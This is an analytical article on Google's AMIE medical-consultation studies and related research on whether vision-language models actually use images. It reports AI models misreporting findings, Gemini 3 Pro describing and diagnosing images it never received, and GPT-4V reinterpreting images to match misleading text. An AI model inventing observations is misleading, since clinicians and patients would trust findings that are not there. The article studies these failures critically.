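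| The doctor or AMIE reported a finding that was not in the artifact | Lower for both | The physicians' drop was significantly larger |

These comparisons are between different consultations, often about different patients, so something other than the artifact could explain the results. For example, specialists judged quality by whether the artifact was good enough for them to make a clinical decision. A sharp ECG could fail that test if the heart condition was hard to identify. Such cases are probably harder in other ways too, so accuracy might have dropped even for a doctor who never opened the file.

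The specialists also made their judgements after the consultation, with the correct diagnosis in front of them. If a physician looked at a photograph and then named the right disease, a specialist would naturally conclude that the physician had used the photograph well. The link between good use of the artifact and accuracy could therefore exist partly because correct diagnoses led specialists to rate that use more highly.

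Even if using an artifact well does improve the diagnosis, a similar gain on both sides does not explain why AMIE did better. AMIE would also have to use artifacts well more often:

lead explained = (gain from good use) × (AMIE's rate of good use − physicians' rate)

Specialists rated AMIE higher than the physicians on the use of images and documents, but Saab and colleagues do not calculate how much of AMIE's lead in accuracy this explains. For example, if good use raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, and AMIE managed it in 90% of consultations and physicians in 70%, the difference would account for a lead of 4 points.

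Saab and colleagues interpret AMIE's smaller drop in accuracy on low-quality artifacts as robustness to poor images. It could also mean that AMIE relied on the images less. The researchers argue that if accuracy had stayed the same whatever the image quality, the consultations might not have depended on the images. AMIE came closer to that pattern than the physicians did.

The result on misreporting has the same two possible explanations. Saab and colleagues suggest that AMIE's structured reasoning may help it recover from a misread artifact, but a misread photograph would also do little harm to a diagnosis based mainly on what the patient typed.

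### Images without a conversation

Saab and colleagues also ran a more controlled test with simulated patients. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed possible diagnoses from the images alone, while AMIE had the images and a full conversation. Accuracy was markedly lower without the conversation, which improved accuracy on all four collections of cases.

This measures what the conversation adds to the images. Finding out what the images add to the conversation takes a different subtraction:

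value of the conversation = accuracy with both − accuracy with the artifact alone

value of the artifact = accuracy with both − accuracy with the conversation alone

The preprint has no result for the conversation alone, so the published comparison can't show how much the images added to it. Suppose a system scores 40% with images alone and 80% with both. The images would add 30 points if it scored 50% with the conversation alone, but only 2 points if it scored 78%.

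The comparison with the images-only version probably also overstates the value of the conversation. That version lacked AMIE's control program as well as the dialogue, and in the separate ablation the program alone raised top-1 accuracy by 5 to 9 points. In the ECG cases, Gemini generated the symptoms to fit the diagnosis, so the conversation could reveal the diagnosis.

Measuring how much the artifacts contributed to AMIE's lead over the physicians would also require the physicians' results without artifacts. If photographs improved both AMIE's and the physicians' accuracy by 20 points, the gap between them would stay the same.

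### The bumps with a dent in the middle

The published skin case shows how an actor can describe a photograph's contents. The woman with bumps on her forearm had molluscum contagiosum, which typically causes small, smooth bumps with a central dent. In its first message, AMIE asked what colour the bumps were and whether they were raised. Before AMIE had asked for a photograph, the actor replied that they were small, round, smooth and skin-coloured, and that each had "a tiny dent in the middle".

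When the photograph arrived, AMIE described the dent again and added two details the actor had not typed, a slightly reddish colour and a mostly linear arrangement. The linear arrangement was probably correct. The scenario listed the Koebner phenomenon, in which spots appear along a line of injured skin, as an alternative diagnosis, so whoever wrote it had probably seen a line too. AMIE's report ranked lichen striatus, a rash that forms a line, second. The photograph may therefore have influenced the rest of the list, but AMIE did not need it to rank molluscum first.

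The physician asked for a photograph immediately and received it before the actor mentioned the dent. The actor then typed the same description, word for word, which suggests it came from the scenario. Saab and colleagues write that this physician used the images in reasoning without discussing them with the patient. But the physician told the patient that the suspected diagnosis was "based on your description", citing the colour and the dent, and wanted a better look before being certain. The typed history was enough for both of them in this case.

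Other published examples are similar. AMIE already had scabies first on its hidden list before the patient sent a photograph. In the thyroid case, AMIE ranked an underactive thyroid first in its notes while still listing thyroid tests as missing. Many doctors would have suspected the condition without a blood test, because the patient had described tiredness, weight gain, dry skin, constipation and feeling cold, and her mother had a thyroid problem.

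An artifact can still be useful when it doesn't change the order of the list of diagnoses. The blood results confirmed the thyroid diagnosis and helped distinguish it from the milder, subclinical form, in which levels of the hormone T4 are normal. Top-*k* accuracy does not measure this gain in certainty.

Of the published artifacts, the ECG is the most likely to have changed an outcome, because AMIE and the physician read the same tracing differently. However, the man also described more worrying symptoms to the physician than to AMIE.

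### Other systems with the image removed

Researchers have run the missing comparison on other models. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, used 945 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has a medical image, a question and five possible answers. Some questions include a patient's history, and others ask little more than what the diagnosis is. GPT-4V Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored as follows:

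| Information given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Image and text | 63% |
| Text only | 48% |
| Image only | 37% |
| None (random guessing) | 20% |

On average, adding the image to the text raised the model's score by 15 points, and adding the text to the image raised it by 26. Both gains depended heavily on the length of the text. When the text contained almost no information about the patient, the model did as well with the image alone as with both. When the text was long and informative, the model did as well without the image. The people who took the quiz did not do better on questions with more text.

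Buckley and colleagues then took 348 cases that the model had answered correctly from the image alone and added misleading text. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. A fictional patient history that pointed to the wrong disease reduced it to 6.8%. The model often reinterpreted the image to fit the text.

Adding images to the text of 69 long written cases from the same journal either made no difference or worsened the results. Buckley and colleagues list the arrival of newer models as one of the study's limitations.

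AMIE's situation most resembles the cases with informative text, because it has usually collected a detailed history by the time it makes a diagnosis. If Gemini 2.0 Flash behaves like GPT-4V Turbo, a picture would add least at that point. AMIE's program does make the model describe an upload's main features before drawing conclusions, which might make it examine the upload more carefully, but the model already has the patient's account when it writes that description.

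Newer models can do well on many tests without the images. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on six collections of questions about images and videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy, and the share was highest on medical questions. This ratio overstates how much the text helps, because models get some answers right by guessing. In Buckley and colleagues' quiz, the score with text alone was 76% of the score with text and images (48 ÷ 63), but 65% after subtracting the 20 points available by guessing from both scores (28 ÷ 43).

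Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose skin photographs and ECGs that they had never sent. Its answers sometimes mentioned the missing image but more often described a disease, and melanoma and heart attack were among the common diagnoses. A detailed description of a skin photograph is therefore no better evidence that the model read the image than a detailed description of an ECG.

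Models differ in how much their answers depend on the image. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* describes a test that replaced cancer scans with blank images. On liver MRI scans, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 12 to 16 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.6's results barely changed. On one set of lung questions, Claude scored 73% with a blank image and 56% with the actual scan. These differences make it risky to apply any one model's result to AMIE.

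### Swapping one patient's image for another's

Removing an image also changes the task, because a model may refuse to answer or start to guess. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, therefore kept the question fixed and swapped the X-ray. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a particular abnormality. They then replaced the X-ray with another patient's, which either had the same correct answer or the opposite one. A system that reads the X-ray should change its answer in the second case but not in the first:

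evidence of reading = (share of answers changed when the correct answer flips) − (share changed when it stays the same)

They calculated this only for questions that a system had originally answered correctly. For Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the result was 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7 points. The model was using the X-rays, but it kept about half of its correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. Another model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question, whatever the picture showed.

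Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. A language model that received no X-rays answered 55.3% of all questions correctly, a higher score than two of the systems that received them. On a subset in which the abnormality was always present, it scored 91.8% because it usually answered yes.

### Real consultations in which the images mattered

The best evidence that images can add a lot comes from *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which uses 5,620 real consultations from JD Health, a Chinese online healthcare company. Patients had uploaded items such as skin photographs, laboratory reports and prescriptions. Each model had to write the doctor's next message, and another model graded it against criteria that physicians had approved for that case. The leading models scored between 23.2 and 35.1 out of 100 without the images, and 14 to 20 points higher with them.

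Part of this gain arises because Zhou and colleagues selected only moments in a consultation when the doctor needed the images to respond properly. The effect would be smaller in the average consultation. But real patients probably describe their images less than the study's actors did. A patient who sends a photograph of a rash has little reason to describe it, whereas the actors had a written description on the screen throughout the chat. AMIE might therefore depend on images more in practice than in the study, and weaknesses in reading them would matter more.

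The same consultations give little evidence that language models beat doctors by taking better histories. When the next step was to ask the patient for more information, the doctors' original replies scored about 70, while every model scored below 50. These models lacked AMIE's control program, but the result is consistent with Tu and colleagues' finding that the text-only AMIE's advantage came from the conclusions it drew. The multimodal version may also have outperformed doctors because of its conclusions. The artifacts may have contributed most when they were documents, the only type for which its lead in accuracy was statistically significant.

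### How to run the missing test

Saab and colleagues could narrow this down with the 210 transcripts they already have. They could remove the artifacts and every comment about them, then have Gemini write a new diagnosis list from what remains. Comparing these lists with ones Gemini makes from the complete transcripts would show how much the artifacts contribute to its diagnoses. Doing the same for the physicians' consultations would show whether AMIE still leads when the same model makes the diagnoses from both sets of interviews.

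Old transcripts would not give a perfect answer, because AMIE or the physician asked some questions only after seeing the picture. New consultations in which the actor has nothing to upload would avoid this problem and also show whether AMIE asks better questions when it cannot see a rash. Physicians would have to take part under the same conditions. For photographs and ECGs, the team could also substitute another patient's image, as in Liang and colleagues' ECG test.

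## How specialists and patient actors rated the consultations

Most of the study's 41 measures are specialists' and patient actors' opinions of how well AMIE or the physician handled a consultation. AMIE did better on 36 of the 41, including empathy and the quality of its management plans. These results are good evidence that people liked AMIE's replies in these chats, but weaker evidence that it made better medical decisions.

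### The scoring sheets

Saab and colleagues took most of the questions from the text-only study, which had adapted them from three existing sources:

- The Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills (PACES) is an examination that the Royal College of Physicians in Britain uses to test history-taking, among other skills. Its criteria include showing empathy and managing a patient's concerns.
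- The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has a questionnaire for patients (GMCPQ). It asks, for example, whether the doctor was polite, listened, explained the condition and seemed honest.
- A 2013 review by King and Hoppe of best practice in patient-centred communication (PCCBP) supplied further criteria, such as whether the doctor asks for the patient's own view of the illness.

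Specialists also rated the diagnosis and the management plan. Most questions had five possible answers, which the team charted on a common scale from "very unfavourable" to "very favourable". Some were yes-or-no questions, and one, on the completeness of the diagnosis list, had four possible answers.

The team wrote a new rubric for the images and documents, called Multimodal Understanding and Handling (MUH). Two of its eleven questions are about the case rather than the doctor: whether the artifact was good enough for the specialist to make a clinical decision, and whether a reasonable clinician would have requested more artifacts of the same kind. The other nine compare AMIE with the physicians, so they must be the nine in the headline result.

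| Measure | What the rater judged | Scale | Rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Whether the doctor acknowledged the artifact and referred to it | Yes or no | Specialist |
| Further requests | How fully the doctor asked for additional artifacts, if any were needed | 1–5 | Specialist |
| Interpretation | How accurately the doctor identified the important findings | 1–5 | Specialist |
| Misreporting on the form | Whether the form described something not in the artifact | No; yes, but clinically insignificant; yes, and clinically significant | Specialist |
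| Misreporting in the chat | Whether the doctor did so during the conversation | Same three options | Specialist |
| Reasoning | Whether the doctor used the artifact appropriately to guide the conversation and support the reasoning | Yes or no | Specialist |
| Accuracy of answers | How accurately the doctor answered questions about the artifact | 1–5 | Specialist |
| Helpfulness of answers | How well the doctor addressed what the patient wanted to know about the artifact | 1–5 | Patient actor |
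| Explanation | How clearly, concisely and understandably the doctor explained the findings | 1–5 | Patient actor |

The preprint's abstract credits the whole result to the specialists, but the count only reaches nine with the two questions that the actors answered.

### Where AMIE led and where it did not

AMIE led on seven of the nine MUH measures. The preprint's text describes higher ratings for AMIE on six: engagement, interpretation, reasoning, accuracy of answers, and both of the actors' questions. The seventh is either further requests or one of the two misreporting measures. In Google's announcement, Saab and Freyberg describe misreporting as "statistically indistinguishable" between AMIE and the physicians. If that applies to both misreporting measures, the seventh is further requests.

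A lead on further requests would be the least reliable of the seven, because specialists answered that question only if they thought more artifacts were needed, which reduced the number of ratings. They made that judgement separately for each consultation, so they may have scored AMIE and the physicians on partly different cases.

AMIE led on 29 of the other 32 measures. Saab and colleagues do not name the three exceptions in their text, but they report that specialists preferred AMIE on all items concerning diagnosis, management and history-taking. They also report that the actors rated it significantly higher for politeness, listening, explaining the condition, involving the patient in decisions, honesty, rapport, empathy and managing concerns (p < 0.01 for each). The exceptions are probably among the remaining questions on communication. Advice on escalating a case was one of the specialists'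 two exceptions in the text-only study, but it seems not to be one here, since Saab and Freyberg list it as something for which AMIE received higher scores.

For skin, ECG and document cases alike, specialists rated AMIE's diagnoses and management plans as more appropriate than the physicians', and actors said they would be happier to return to AMIE (p < 0.001 for each). In all three groups, specialists also rated AMIE higher for interpreting the artifact (p < 0.001) and for reasoning with it (p < 0.05).

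AMIE did better on the specialists' ratings of diagnosis than on diagnostic accuracy, where its lead was significant only for documents. Specialists using a five-point scale can give credit for a near miss or a sensible list of alternatives, so their ratings may reflect real differences that a right-or-wrong score misses. But they had also read the conversations, and a fluent explanation may have led them to rate the same diagnosis more highly.

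The skin case shows why the plan that pleases a patient is not always the better one. AMIE offered the woman with bumps on her forearm a possible skin scraping or biopsy to confirm the diagnosis, although it had described the condition as harmless and likely to clear up by itself. She agreed at once because she wanted to know exactly what the bumps were. AMIE also explained the treatments and how the infection spreads at greater length than the physician did, and she thanked it for easing her concerns. The physician told her that a doctor should be able to make the diagnosis with a closer look, and advised her to avoid scratching, cover the bumps around other people and wash her hands often. Many doctors would prefer the physician's plan, which involved no procedure and included practical advice on protecting others. Saab and colleagues do not publish the scores for individual consultations,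 so it is unclear which plan the dermatologists preferred.

### From three opinions to one verdict

Each specialist scored both consultations for a case, so the team could tell for every question whether that specialist preferred AMIE, preferred the physician or scored both equally. The team then combined the three specialists' preferences by majority vote. For example, AMIE won if two specialists preferred it and one preferred the physician. The result was a tie if at least two specialists scored both equally, or if one preferred AMIE, one preferred the physician and one scored both equally. The team didn't need a vote for the patient actors' ratings, because only one actor took part in each case.

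Voting limits the influence of one unusually harsh or generous specialist, but it does not record the size of a preference. A score of 5 against 4 counts as much as 5 against 1, so AMIE could win most cases by a single point. The charts in the preprint show how the original ratings were spread, but the text gives p-values without average scores, and a small difference can have a very low p-value if it is consistent.

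To compare the number of wins, the team used a one-sided chi-squared test. In its simplest form, with *A* for the cases AMIE won and *P* for those the physicians won, the calculation is:

χ² = (*A* − *P*)² ÷ (*A* + *P*)

If AMIE won 40 cases, the physicians won 25, and the other 40 were ties, χ² would be 15² ÷ 65, or about 3.5, giving a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. A two-sided test, which allows for a lead in either direction, would give about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The choice of test could therefore change whether a close result counts as significant, but not a result with p < 0.001.

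The preprint also describes a regression for the original five-point ratings. For each point *j* on the scale, it has this form:

log(P(rating above *j*) ÷ P(rating at or below *j*)) = scenario effect + AMIE effect − threshold for *j*

This model uses more of the information in the ratings than the vote does. It assumes that AMIE changes the odds of a better rating by the same factor at every step of the scale, whether from poor to fair or from good to excellent.

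The caption of a chart showing results by type of case lists a third method, the McNemar test, which compares paired yes-or-no answers. Several questions in that chart had five options, and Saab and colleagues do not explain how they reduced these to two. They also do not make clear which of the three methods produced the counts of 7 and 29.

These uncertainties matter more for individual measures than for the overall pattern. If AMIE and the physicians had been equally good on everything, 41 tests at the 5% level would have put AMIE ahead by chance on about two measures on average. AMIE was ahead on 36, though a few qualities of its writing could have raised many of these scores at once.

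### Misreporting

A system that reads images can describe things that are not there, and a patient cannot easily notice. Specialists checked for this in both the chat and the form. In their May 2025 preprint, Saab and colleagues report no significant difference between AMIE and the physicians for any of the three types of case (p > 0.05), and Google's announcement of 1 May 2025 gives the same result. According to a May 2026 report on the *Nature Medicine* version, however, AMIE misreported less often than the physicians.

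The journal version may contain a revised analysis, such as a test that combined all the cases and could detect a difference too small to show up in groups of 35. Without a known reason for the change, the more cautious reading is that AMIE did no worse than the physicians, since it did not misreport more than they did in any of the three accounts.

The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that AMIE and the physicians misreported findings equally often. In most consultations, misreporting either happens or it doesn't, and with 35 cases only a large gap would be significant. If AMIE never misreported anything in the ECG cases, and each consultation received one verdict, the physicians would have had to misreport something in at least six of the 35 (17%) for a two-sided McNemar test to reach p < 0.05. The preprint's text doesn't give the misreporting rate for either side.

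AMIE probably had more opportunities to invent findings. In the chest-pain case, it described eight features of the ECG, while the physician mentioned two. If specialists found invented findings in the same share of AMIE's and physicians' consultations, AMIE was more reliable per statement. But any serious mistake affects the patient, however many correct statements surround it.

The measure also depended on how carefully the specialists checked the artifacts, which appeared on their screen as links they had to open in new tabs. A specialist who skipped this step, or glanced at the picture and trusted a confident description, would have missed an invented detail. Saab and colleagues do not report how often the three specialists agreed about misreporting, which would have given some idea of how reliably they spotted it.

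Omissions do not count as misreporting. The interpretation measure covers them but combines them with errors, so a doctor who missed half of the important findings could get the same middling score as one who described half of them wrongly. These failures may need different remedies, because an omission might only require another look at the image, while an invented finding can misdirect the diagnosis.

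### Two conversations about an underactive thyroid

The raters compared, for example, AMIE's and the physician's consultations with the woman who had fatigue. She sent her blood results at the start of both chats and later asked each of them to go through the results with her.

| Her question | AMIE's answer | The physician's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What do the results show? | TSH is 10.0 against a normal range of 0.4 to 4.0, and T3 and T4 are below their ranges. The thyroid is probably not making enough hormone. The blood count is normal. | "your TSH is high your T3 and T4 are low" |
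| Is the condition hereditary, and should relatives have a test? | It can run in families, so she might discuss it with hers. | Doctors do not test children without symptoms, and the condition is uncommon at such a young age. |
| How can she start treatment? | A doctor would usually prescribe levothyroxine and adjust the dose. AMIE cannot prescribe, but can suggest ways to find a doctor. | The physician will fax a prescription. She should take it once a day and repeat the blood test in four to six weeks. |

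AMIE's answer about the blood results was about 80 words, and the physician's was ten. AMIE also asked the patient whether its answer had made things clearer. When she asked what the diagnosis meant, AMIE explained that thyroid hormones affect energy, metabolism and thinking, which accounted for several of her symptoms. The physician had named the condition just before she asked about the results, but did not explain what it was. AMIE's answer was plainly better on the measures for explaining findings.

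AMIE's advantage is less clear in the rest of the consultation. The physician asked about the patient's medical history, periods and vital signs, and AMIE asked about none of these. Her heart rate was 58, and a slow pulse is common with an underactive thyroid. The physician also gave a more useful answer about testing the patient's children, while AMIE did not say whether anyone in the family needed a test.

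In real life, the physician's patient would have left with a prescription and a date for a repeat test. AMIE's patient would have understood her condition better, but she had no doctor and would still have needed to find one. AMIE gave her sensible suggestions, such as asking her insurer or a local hospital. The delay would have been a disadvantage of seeing AMIE for a real patient, but it did not affect the actor because she did not have the disease.

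The physician's brevity made the consultation less safe as well as less polite. When the woman asked about side effects, the physician answered, "not really. you'll feel much better". Too high a dose of levothyroxine can cause a racing heart, among other problems, and a patient should know to report it.

### Long, polite and unhurried replies

Other studies have found the same preference for AI replies. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 comparisons of chatbots with clinicians, and chatbots received significantly higher empathy ratings in 13. Across the 13 studies with data suitable for pooling, chatbots led by 0.87 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a randomly chosen chatbot reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. Another review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based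 AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found a lead of about 1.0.

AMIE's high empathy ratings are therefore unsurprising. They also come from a somewhat better method than most earlier ratings. AMIE's patient actors rated conversations they had taken part in, while all the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review were observers. Fourteen of the 15 studies in the review also used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question. The other study used an established ten-item scale and found the smallest chatbot lead in the pooled analysis, 0.15 standard deviations. One study is not enough to attribute the smaller lead to the scale, but it is a reason to be careful with single questions about empathy.

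Length seems to explain part of the preference. In one of the reviewed studies, a chatbot's full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than replies from plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but its brief replies did not. *Empathy AI in healthcare* also reports that longer responses tended to get higher compassion ratings. AMIE's replies to the woman with fatigue were many times longer than the physician's, so length could have given AMIE a considerable advantage.

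Longer replies also differ in content. For *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025), trained coders examined chatbot and physician replies to 65 medical questions from an online forum, without knowing who had written each reply. The largest difference was that the physicians' replies seemed more rushed, scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.11 for the chatbot's. The chatbot's replies also showed more attention to what the patient had written, used more collaborative language and were more clearly structured. Differences in reassurance and in acknowledging the patient's feelings were smaller.

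This fits the thyroid case well. AMIE used the woman's name, repeated her symptoms back to her and offered to answer more questions, while the physician's replies read as if written in a hurry. AMIE also had instructions to be empathetic, at least in the simulated consultations, and such instructions may matter. In one of the two studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review that favoured humans, dermatologists used more empathetic language than a medical chatbot that had not been specifically told to show empathy.

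Ruben and colleagues' experiment also bears on what happened when AMIE's style gave it away. They showed 1,454 people one reply each, with a label that attributed it, truthfully or not, to a physician or a chatbot. The average empathy ratings, out of 5, were:

| | Chatbot wrote the reply | Physician wrote the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Label named a physician | 3.65 | 2.58 |
| Label named a chatbot | 3.30 | 2.33 |

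Scores differed by about 1 point depending on who actually wrote the reply, and by about 0.3 depending on the label. People preferred the chatbot's replies even when they knew the source, but they scored any reply lower if they thought a chatbot had written it. If AMIE's raters reacted the same way, recognising AMIE would have lowered its empathy scores, and the failed blinding would not explain its lead. However, Howcroft and colleagues cite a study in which the advantage of AI-assisted replies disappeared once people learned that AI had helped to write them.

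The comparison with physicians also depends on the conditions they work in. Ruben and colleagues warn that the physicians in their study answered strangers on a forum, anonymously and in their own time, so their answers are unlikely to represent how they treat their own patients. Clinicians answered their own patients in only two of the studies Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. The chatbot scored higher in one and the dermatologists in the other. The physicians in the AMIE study also wrote to people they had never met and would not see again.

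Physicians may do better when they can write without a patient waiting for each message. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared texts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty health professionals rated the texts for empathy. An estimated 43.0% of scores for physicians' texts and 42.1% for AI texts were 4 or above, compared with 85.2% for AI drafts that physicians had revised. The setting is far from primary care, but the result shows that AI writing does not always seem more empathetic than a physician's.

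### Putting the findings into words

Saab and colleagues think that patients valued AMIE's descriptions of what it saw. When AMIE told the woman with bumps on her forearm what the photograph showed, this may have reassured her that the picture had arrived and that the doctor was looking at the right part of it. It also let her connect the conclusion to something she could see for herself. When a physician examines a photograph and moves straight to the next question, the patient cannot tell whether the physician understood it just as well.

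The explanation is plausible, although Saab and colleagues inferred it from the ratings and did not ask the actors why they preferred AMIE. A doctor in a clinic can show attention by leaning closer to a rash, but in a chat they can only show it in writing. The physicians could easily adopt the habit, since one sentence about the photograph would often be enough.

This habit directly raises scores on the MUH rubric. A physician who studied an ECG without writing about it would score "no" for engagement and might also lose marks for reasoning, because specialists judged both from the transcript. Both scores therefore depend on how much of the doctor's thinking is written down as well as how good it is. The interpretation measure is less affected because specialists compared the artifact with the findings on the form, though a physician who filled in the form briefly could still lose marks.

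Longer replies do not always help the patient. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots gave longer and more detailed replies than physicians, but that they were harder to read. AMIE's patient actors may have had some medical training, whereas a patient who reads with difficulty might have preferred the physician's short sentences.

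A preference for long, polite replies could distort some ratings but not others. Raters should reward clear, courteous answers when judging how well the doctor explained a blood test or put the patient at ease. But style should not affect the rating of a management plan, because good writing does not make a biopsy more necessary or a drug safer. To measure how much style influenced those ratings, specialists could score the diagnoses and plans from the forms alone, with each reduced to a plain list of conditions, tests and treatments.

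## Tests with video, repeat visits and real patients

Google has also tested AMIE in three settings that the multimodal study left out: video calls, treatment over several visits, and a clinic with real patients. In the video and repeat-visit studies, which used actors as patients, AMIE again did better than physicians. In the clinic, its diagnoses and plans were similar in quality to the physicians', but the physicians' plans were more practical and better value for money. Each study used a different version of AMIE. Patients did not upload photographs or ECGs in any of the three, so the studies tested AMIE's interviewing and reasoning but not its reading of such artifacts.

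### Physicians who could see and hear the patient

The video study by Nagda and colleagues removed the physicians' most obvious handicap, which was having to type. Fifteen professional actors played 100 scenarios, each of them three times, for 300 consultations:

- AMIE held a video call, in which it saw and heard the patient and replied in a synthetic voice.
- AMIE held a text chat.
- One of ten American primary care physicians held a video call.

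Ten physicians saw patients and another 20 graded the consultations, which is why Google's announcement mentions 30. The ten had an average of 4.5 years' experience after residency. They could see and hear the patient, but had to turn their own cameras off because AMIE has no face.

The graders used a 20-point checklist written for each case. The table shows the average share of the available points.

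| Part of the checklist | AMIE by video | Physicians by video | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 86% | 78% | 8 |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 47% | 27 |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% | 12 |
| Communication | 85% | 68% | 17 |
| Overall | 83% | 68% | 15 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. AMIE also put the correct diagnosis first more often. Typing speed cannot explain these results, and neither can extra time, since the average call lasted about nine minutes for both AMIE and the physicians. AMIE did have one advantage after the call. When it filled in the form with its diagnosis and plan, it wrote several drafts of its answers and merged them.

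The study cannot show how much text chat had limited physicians' performance, because none of the physicians in the main comparison used it. A pilot tested both AMIE and physicians by text, audio and video, but with only 20 scenarios.

AMIE's advantage in bedside manner was much weaker on video. In the multimodal study, actors rated it significantly higher than the physicians for empathy, rapport and managing concerns. On video, actors still preferred AMIE for assessing and explaining their condition, but there was no significant difference in empathy or in addressing concerns. They leaned towards the physicians for building rapport and partnership, though not significantly. The systems, actors and physicians were all different, so the comparison is imperfect. But the results would make sense if AMIE's empathy scores in text chat came partly from its long, well-ordered messages, which physicians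 can match more easily by talking than by typing. The physicians also had their cameras off, and might have done better with them on.

Google's accounts of this result differ. Nagda and colleagues write in their abstract that the actors preferred physicians for rapport, but do not mention that the difference was not significant. Palepu and Schaekermann write in the announcement that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the physicians. The graders, who watched the recordings, scored AMIE higher for fostering a relationship (80% against 69%), but the actors took part in the calls and are probably better judges of how the calls felt.

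### Examining a patient through a camera

The largest gap on the checklist was in guiding examinations, where graders gave AMIE 72% and the physicians 39%. AMIE talked patients through simple tests, such as holding out both arms to see whether one drifts, while the physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from the clinic, where they would examine the patient themselves.

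These examinations raised AMIE's checklist score but did not clearly improve its diagnoses. In the text chats, where AMIE could not see the patient, it scored lower on the checklist overall (75%), but its diagnostic accuracy and the appropriateness of its plans were comparable to those of the video version. Nagda and colleagues point out that a patient's history alone settles most outpatient diagnoses, that scores on these scenarios may be close to their ceiling, and that they did not design the cases to be impossible to solve by text.

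The multimodal study did not test AMIE on the same cases without the artifacts, and this comparison is the closest Google has come to doing so. It suggests that in cases like these, AMIE's performance depends mostly on the conversation. That may not apply to skin disease, where the look of a rash can decide the diagnosis. The video study left out skin conditions because actors cannot fake them, so a third of the multimodal study's cases have no counterpart on video.

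The actors found video more convenient than text and better for getting their concerns across. One said in an interview that it was easier to show a painful arm movement than to describe it. Some preferred text for sensitive subjects, for example in a public place where others might overhear.

AMIE still recognizes some visual signs much better than others. In automated tests on short clips, it scored 88% on signs of pain but 29% on emotional state, 24% on tremor and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. In one of the consultations, a patient moved the left knee instead of the right and AMIE missed the mistake. It also cannot interrupt someone who is doing an examination wrongly, because it speaks only after the patient has spoken and then paused.

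### Three visits instead of one

A single consultation cannot show whether a doctor changes a treatment that isn't working. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 three-visit scenarios across five medical specialties. Patient actors held text chats with AMIE and with one of 21 physicians. At later visits, the actors reported new symptoms, test results or the effects of treatment.

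This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, with further medical training. One agent talked to the patient while another planned the care. The planning agent searched a collection of British clinical guidelines, wrote four draft plans and merged them into one that cited the guidelines. The physicians could consult the same collection, with no time limit after the chat.

Three specialists graded every plan. The table shows the share of cases in which their median rating was favourable, with AMIE's figure first.

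| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall plan appropriate | 95% vs 72% | 96% vs 80% | 98% vs 81% |
| Treatments appropriate | 87% vs 66% | 90% vs 62% | 94% vs 71% |
| Treatments precise enough | 96% vs 62% | 95% vs 65% | 95% vs 67% |

AMIE's lead therefore lasted beyond the first visit. The gap in the overall plan narrowed from 23 points to 17, but the gap in treatments was 21 points at the first visit and 23 at the third. These results only partly support the statement in Liévin and colleagues' discussion that the physicians closed the gap over time. At the third visit, the physicians did slightly better at avoiding unnecessary investigations (90% against 88%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

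The most consistent gap between AMIE and the physicians was in the precision of their plans. A plan to "prescribe an antibiotic" is less precise than one that names the drug, the dose and the number of days. A pharmacist needs those details, and leaving them out can cause errors. But the physicians were typing into a blank text box. In a clinic, they would order the drug through software that often suggests a dose, and a pharmacist might query anything odd, so some of the missing detail would probably be filled in.

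The test of memory was also easier than it sounds, because the visits were only one or two days apart, though the story might cover weeks or months. Liévin and colleagues think this helped the physicians, who could still remember the patient. It also means the study did not test care in which a different doctor sees the patient at each visit and works from someone else's notes, as happens to many patients with a long illness.

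Liévin and colleagues also gave AMIE and physicians 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines. On the harder questions, with drug information available, AMIE answered 57.9% correctly and the physicians 47.8%, a significant difference. Access to the right document therefore did not ensure a correct answer. The team had selected questions that Gemini could not answer without the drug label, so the score doesn't indicate how often AMIE would make mistakes in everyday prescribing.

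In one of the study's side experiments, which used simulated consultations, the structure around the model substantially improved history-taking with Gemini 1.5 Flash but made little or no difference with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Saab and colleagues' control program for multimodal AMIE had improved diagnosis with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which came between the two. A stronger model may need less guidance. The video version still benefited from its separate agents, with checklist scores in simulated consultations rising from 71% for the talking agent alone to 87% for the full system. The talking agent must reply within seconds, which leaves it little time to reason, so it benefits more from a second agent that does the planning.

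### How outside experts read the repeat-visit study

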